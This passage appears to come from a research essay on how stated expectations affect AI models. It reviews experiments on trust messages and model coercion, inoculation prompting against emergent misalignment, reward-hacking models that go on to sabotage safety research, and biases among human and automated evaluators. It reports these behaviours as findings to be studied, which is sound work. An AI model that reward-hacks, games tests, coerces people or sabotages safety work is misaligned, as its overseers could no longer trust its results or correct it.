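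However, the messages changed more than the expectation. The trusting message also told the model that it was not being tested, and the distrustful one said that a performance review would decide whether it kept its role. The review changes what the model stands to lose, so it belongs in the incentive factor. A crossed version would present each opinion of the model both with and without the threat to its role.

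A second experiment with Gemini shows that estimating an interaction takes a lot of data. Trust reduced coercion by 22 points when the model could write private notes before acting, and by 7.4 points when it could not. Hryszko concludes that trust can affect the model's actions only if the model can reason first. But the interaction is the difference between the two reductions, 14.6 points. With 100 trials per group, its standard error is about 9.4 points, so a difference that large could arise by chance.

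### Asking for bad behavior during training

Inoculation prompting shows that a model need not meet a stated expectation. Developers use it when training examples teach something useful along with something unwanted. They add an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior to the examples, train the model on them, and remove the instruction when they test or use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment from all three data sets tested that normally cause it, including one of insecure code. A similar-looking prompt that did not mention the unwanted behavior had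 no such benefit.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising. If the prompt already accounts for the Spanish, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it speaks in general. A forecast in a news article differs because it contains no instruction and stays in the training data as a general claim about AI systems.

Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in four settings, usually with at least five training runs per condition. In one setting, a model was trained on programs that pass a visible test but fail on other inputs. Asking for such programs during training made the model write fewer of them later, while unrelated instructions worked much worse. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behavior before training generally gave better protection, with correlations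 from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases examined.

The wording can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against flattery of users who make mistakes in mathematics than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often failed to draw out the unwanted behavior before training, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. By Wichers and colleagues' rule, the prompts that failed should also protect less well.

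MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) extended the method to reinforcement learning. Models that learned to hack their rewards went on to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. According to Hryszko, telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable reduced this other misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent. Jose and Stastny found a similar benefit with their own training tasks but note that another replication found none.

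Jose and Stastny then tried to give a model the same message through documents, in an experiment close to the crossed design. They first trained some copies of Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They then took copies with and without this training and trained them on coding problems, using either a version that rewarded cheating or one that made it impossible. Each condition had four or five runs.

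The documents seemed to work, since models given them described reward hacking favorably even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, these models misbehaved more in other tests than models that had learned to cheat without the documents. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would have a 1 in 126 (0.008) chance of all scoring highest, because there are 126 ways to choose four runs from nine.

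Some of that gap existed before the models learned to cheat, because the documents alone increased misbehavior in one of the tests. The rest suggests that the reading and the reward combined to make the models misbehave more. The documents expressed approval of cheating rather than a prediction that AI systems will cheat, so the experiment varies a different belief from the one in the river-gauge example. The experiment also shows that a model can pass a belief check and still learn something quite different during later training.

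### What human evaluators expect

People who evaluate AI models have expectations too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to one of six language models and independently varied which model they were told they had. Before using it, people who thought they had a better model than they actually had rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who thought they had a worse one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close.

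The quality of the finished work depended on which model was actually used, and the description had no clear effect. Quality rose by an estimated 0.14 standard deviations with each step in the description, from undersold to accurate to oversold, compared with 0.44 for each step in real capability. The data are compatible with a description effect anywhere from about −0.11 to 0.39. This looks like perceptual bias without influence, but the study was too small to rule out influence.

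Morabito and colleagues studied capability, and nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on misbehavior. Researchers could run one simply by giving all evaluators the same transcripts and telling a random half that the model has a record of deceiving its users. Because the transcripts are the same, any difference in ratings would be perceptual bias.

Measuring influence would require the evaluators to talk to the model themselves. In one of Morabito and colleagues' tasks, people who expected a better model sent more messages, but shorter ones, and fewer of their messages were collaborative. An evaluator who expects deception might likewise ask more hostile questions and provoke deception. Graders who saw only the model's answers, and didn't know what the evaluator had been told, could judge whether the model's conduct had changed.

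The same test would be useful for automated graders. Hryszko used Claude models to judge misbehavior, as did Jose and Stastny, and Morabito and colleagues note that it is unclear whether naming the model behind an answer changes an automated grader's score. Researchers could find out by having the grader score each transcript twice, with a different model name attached each time.
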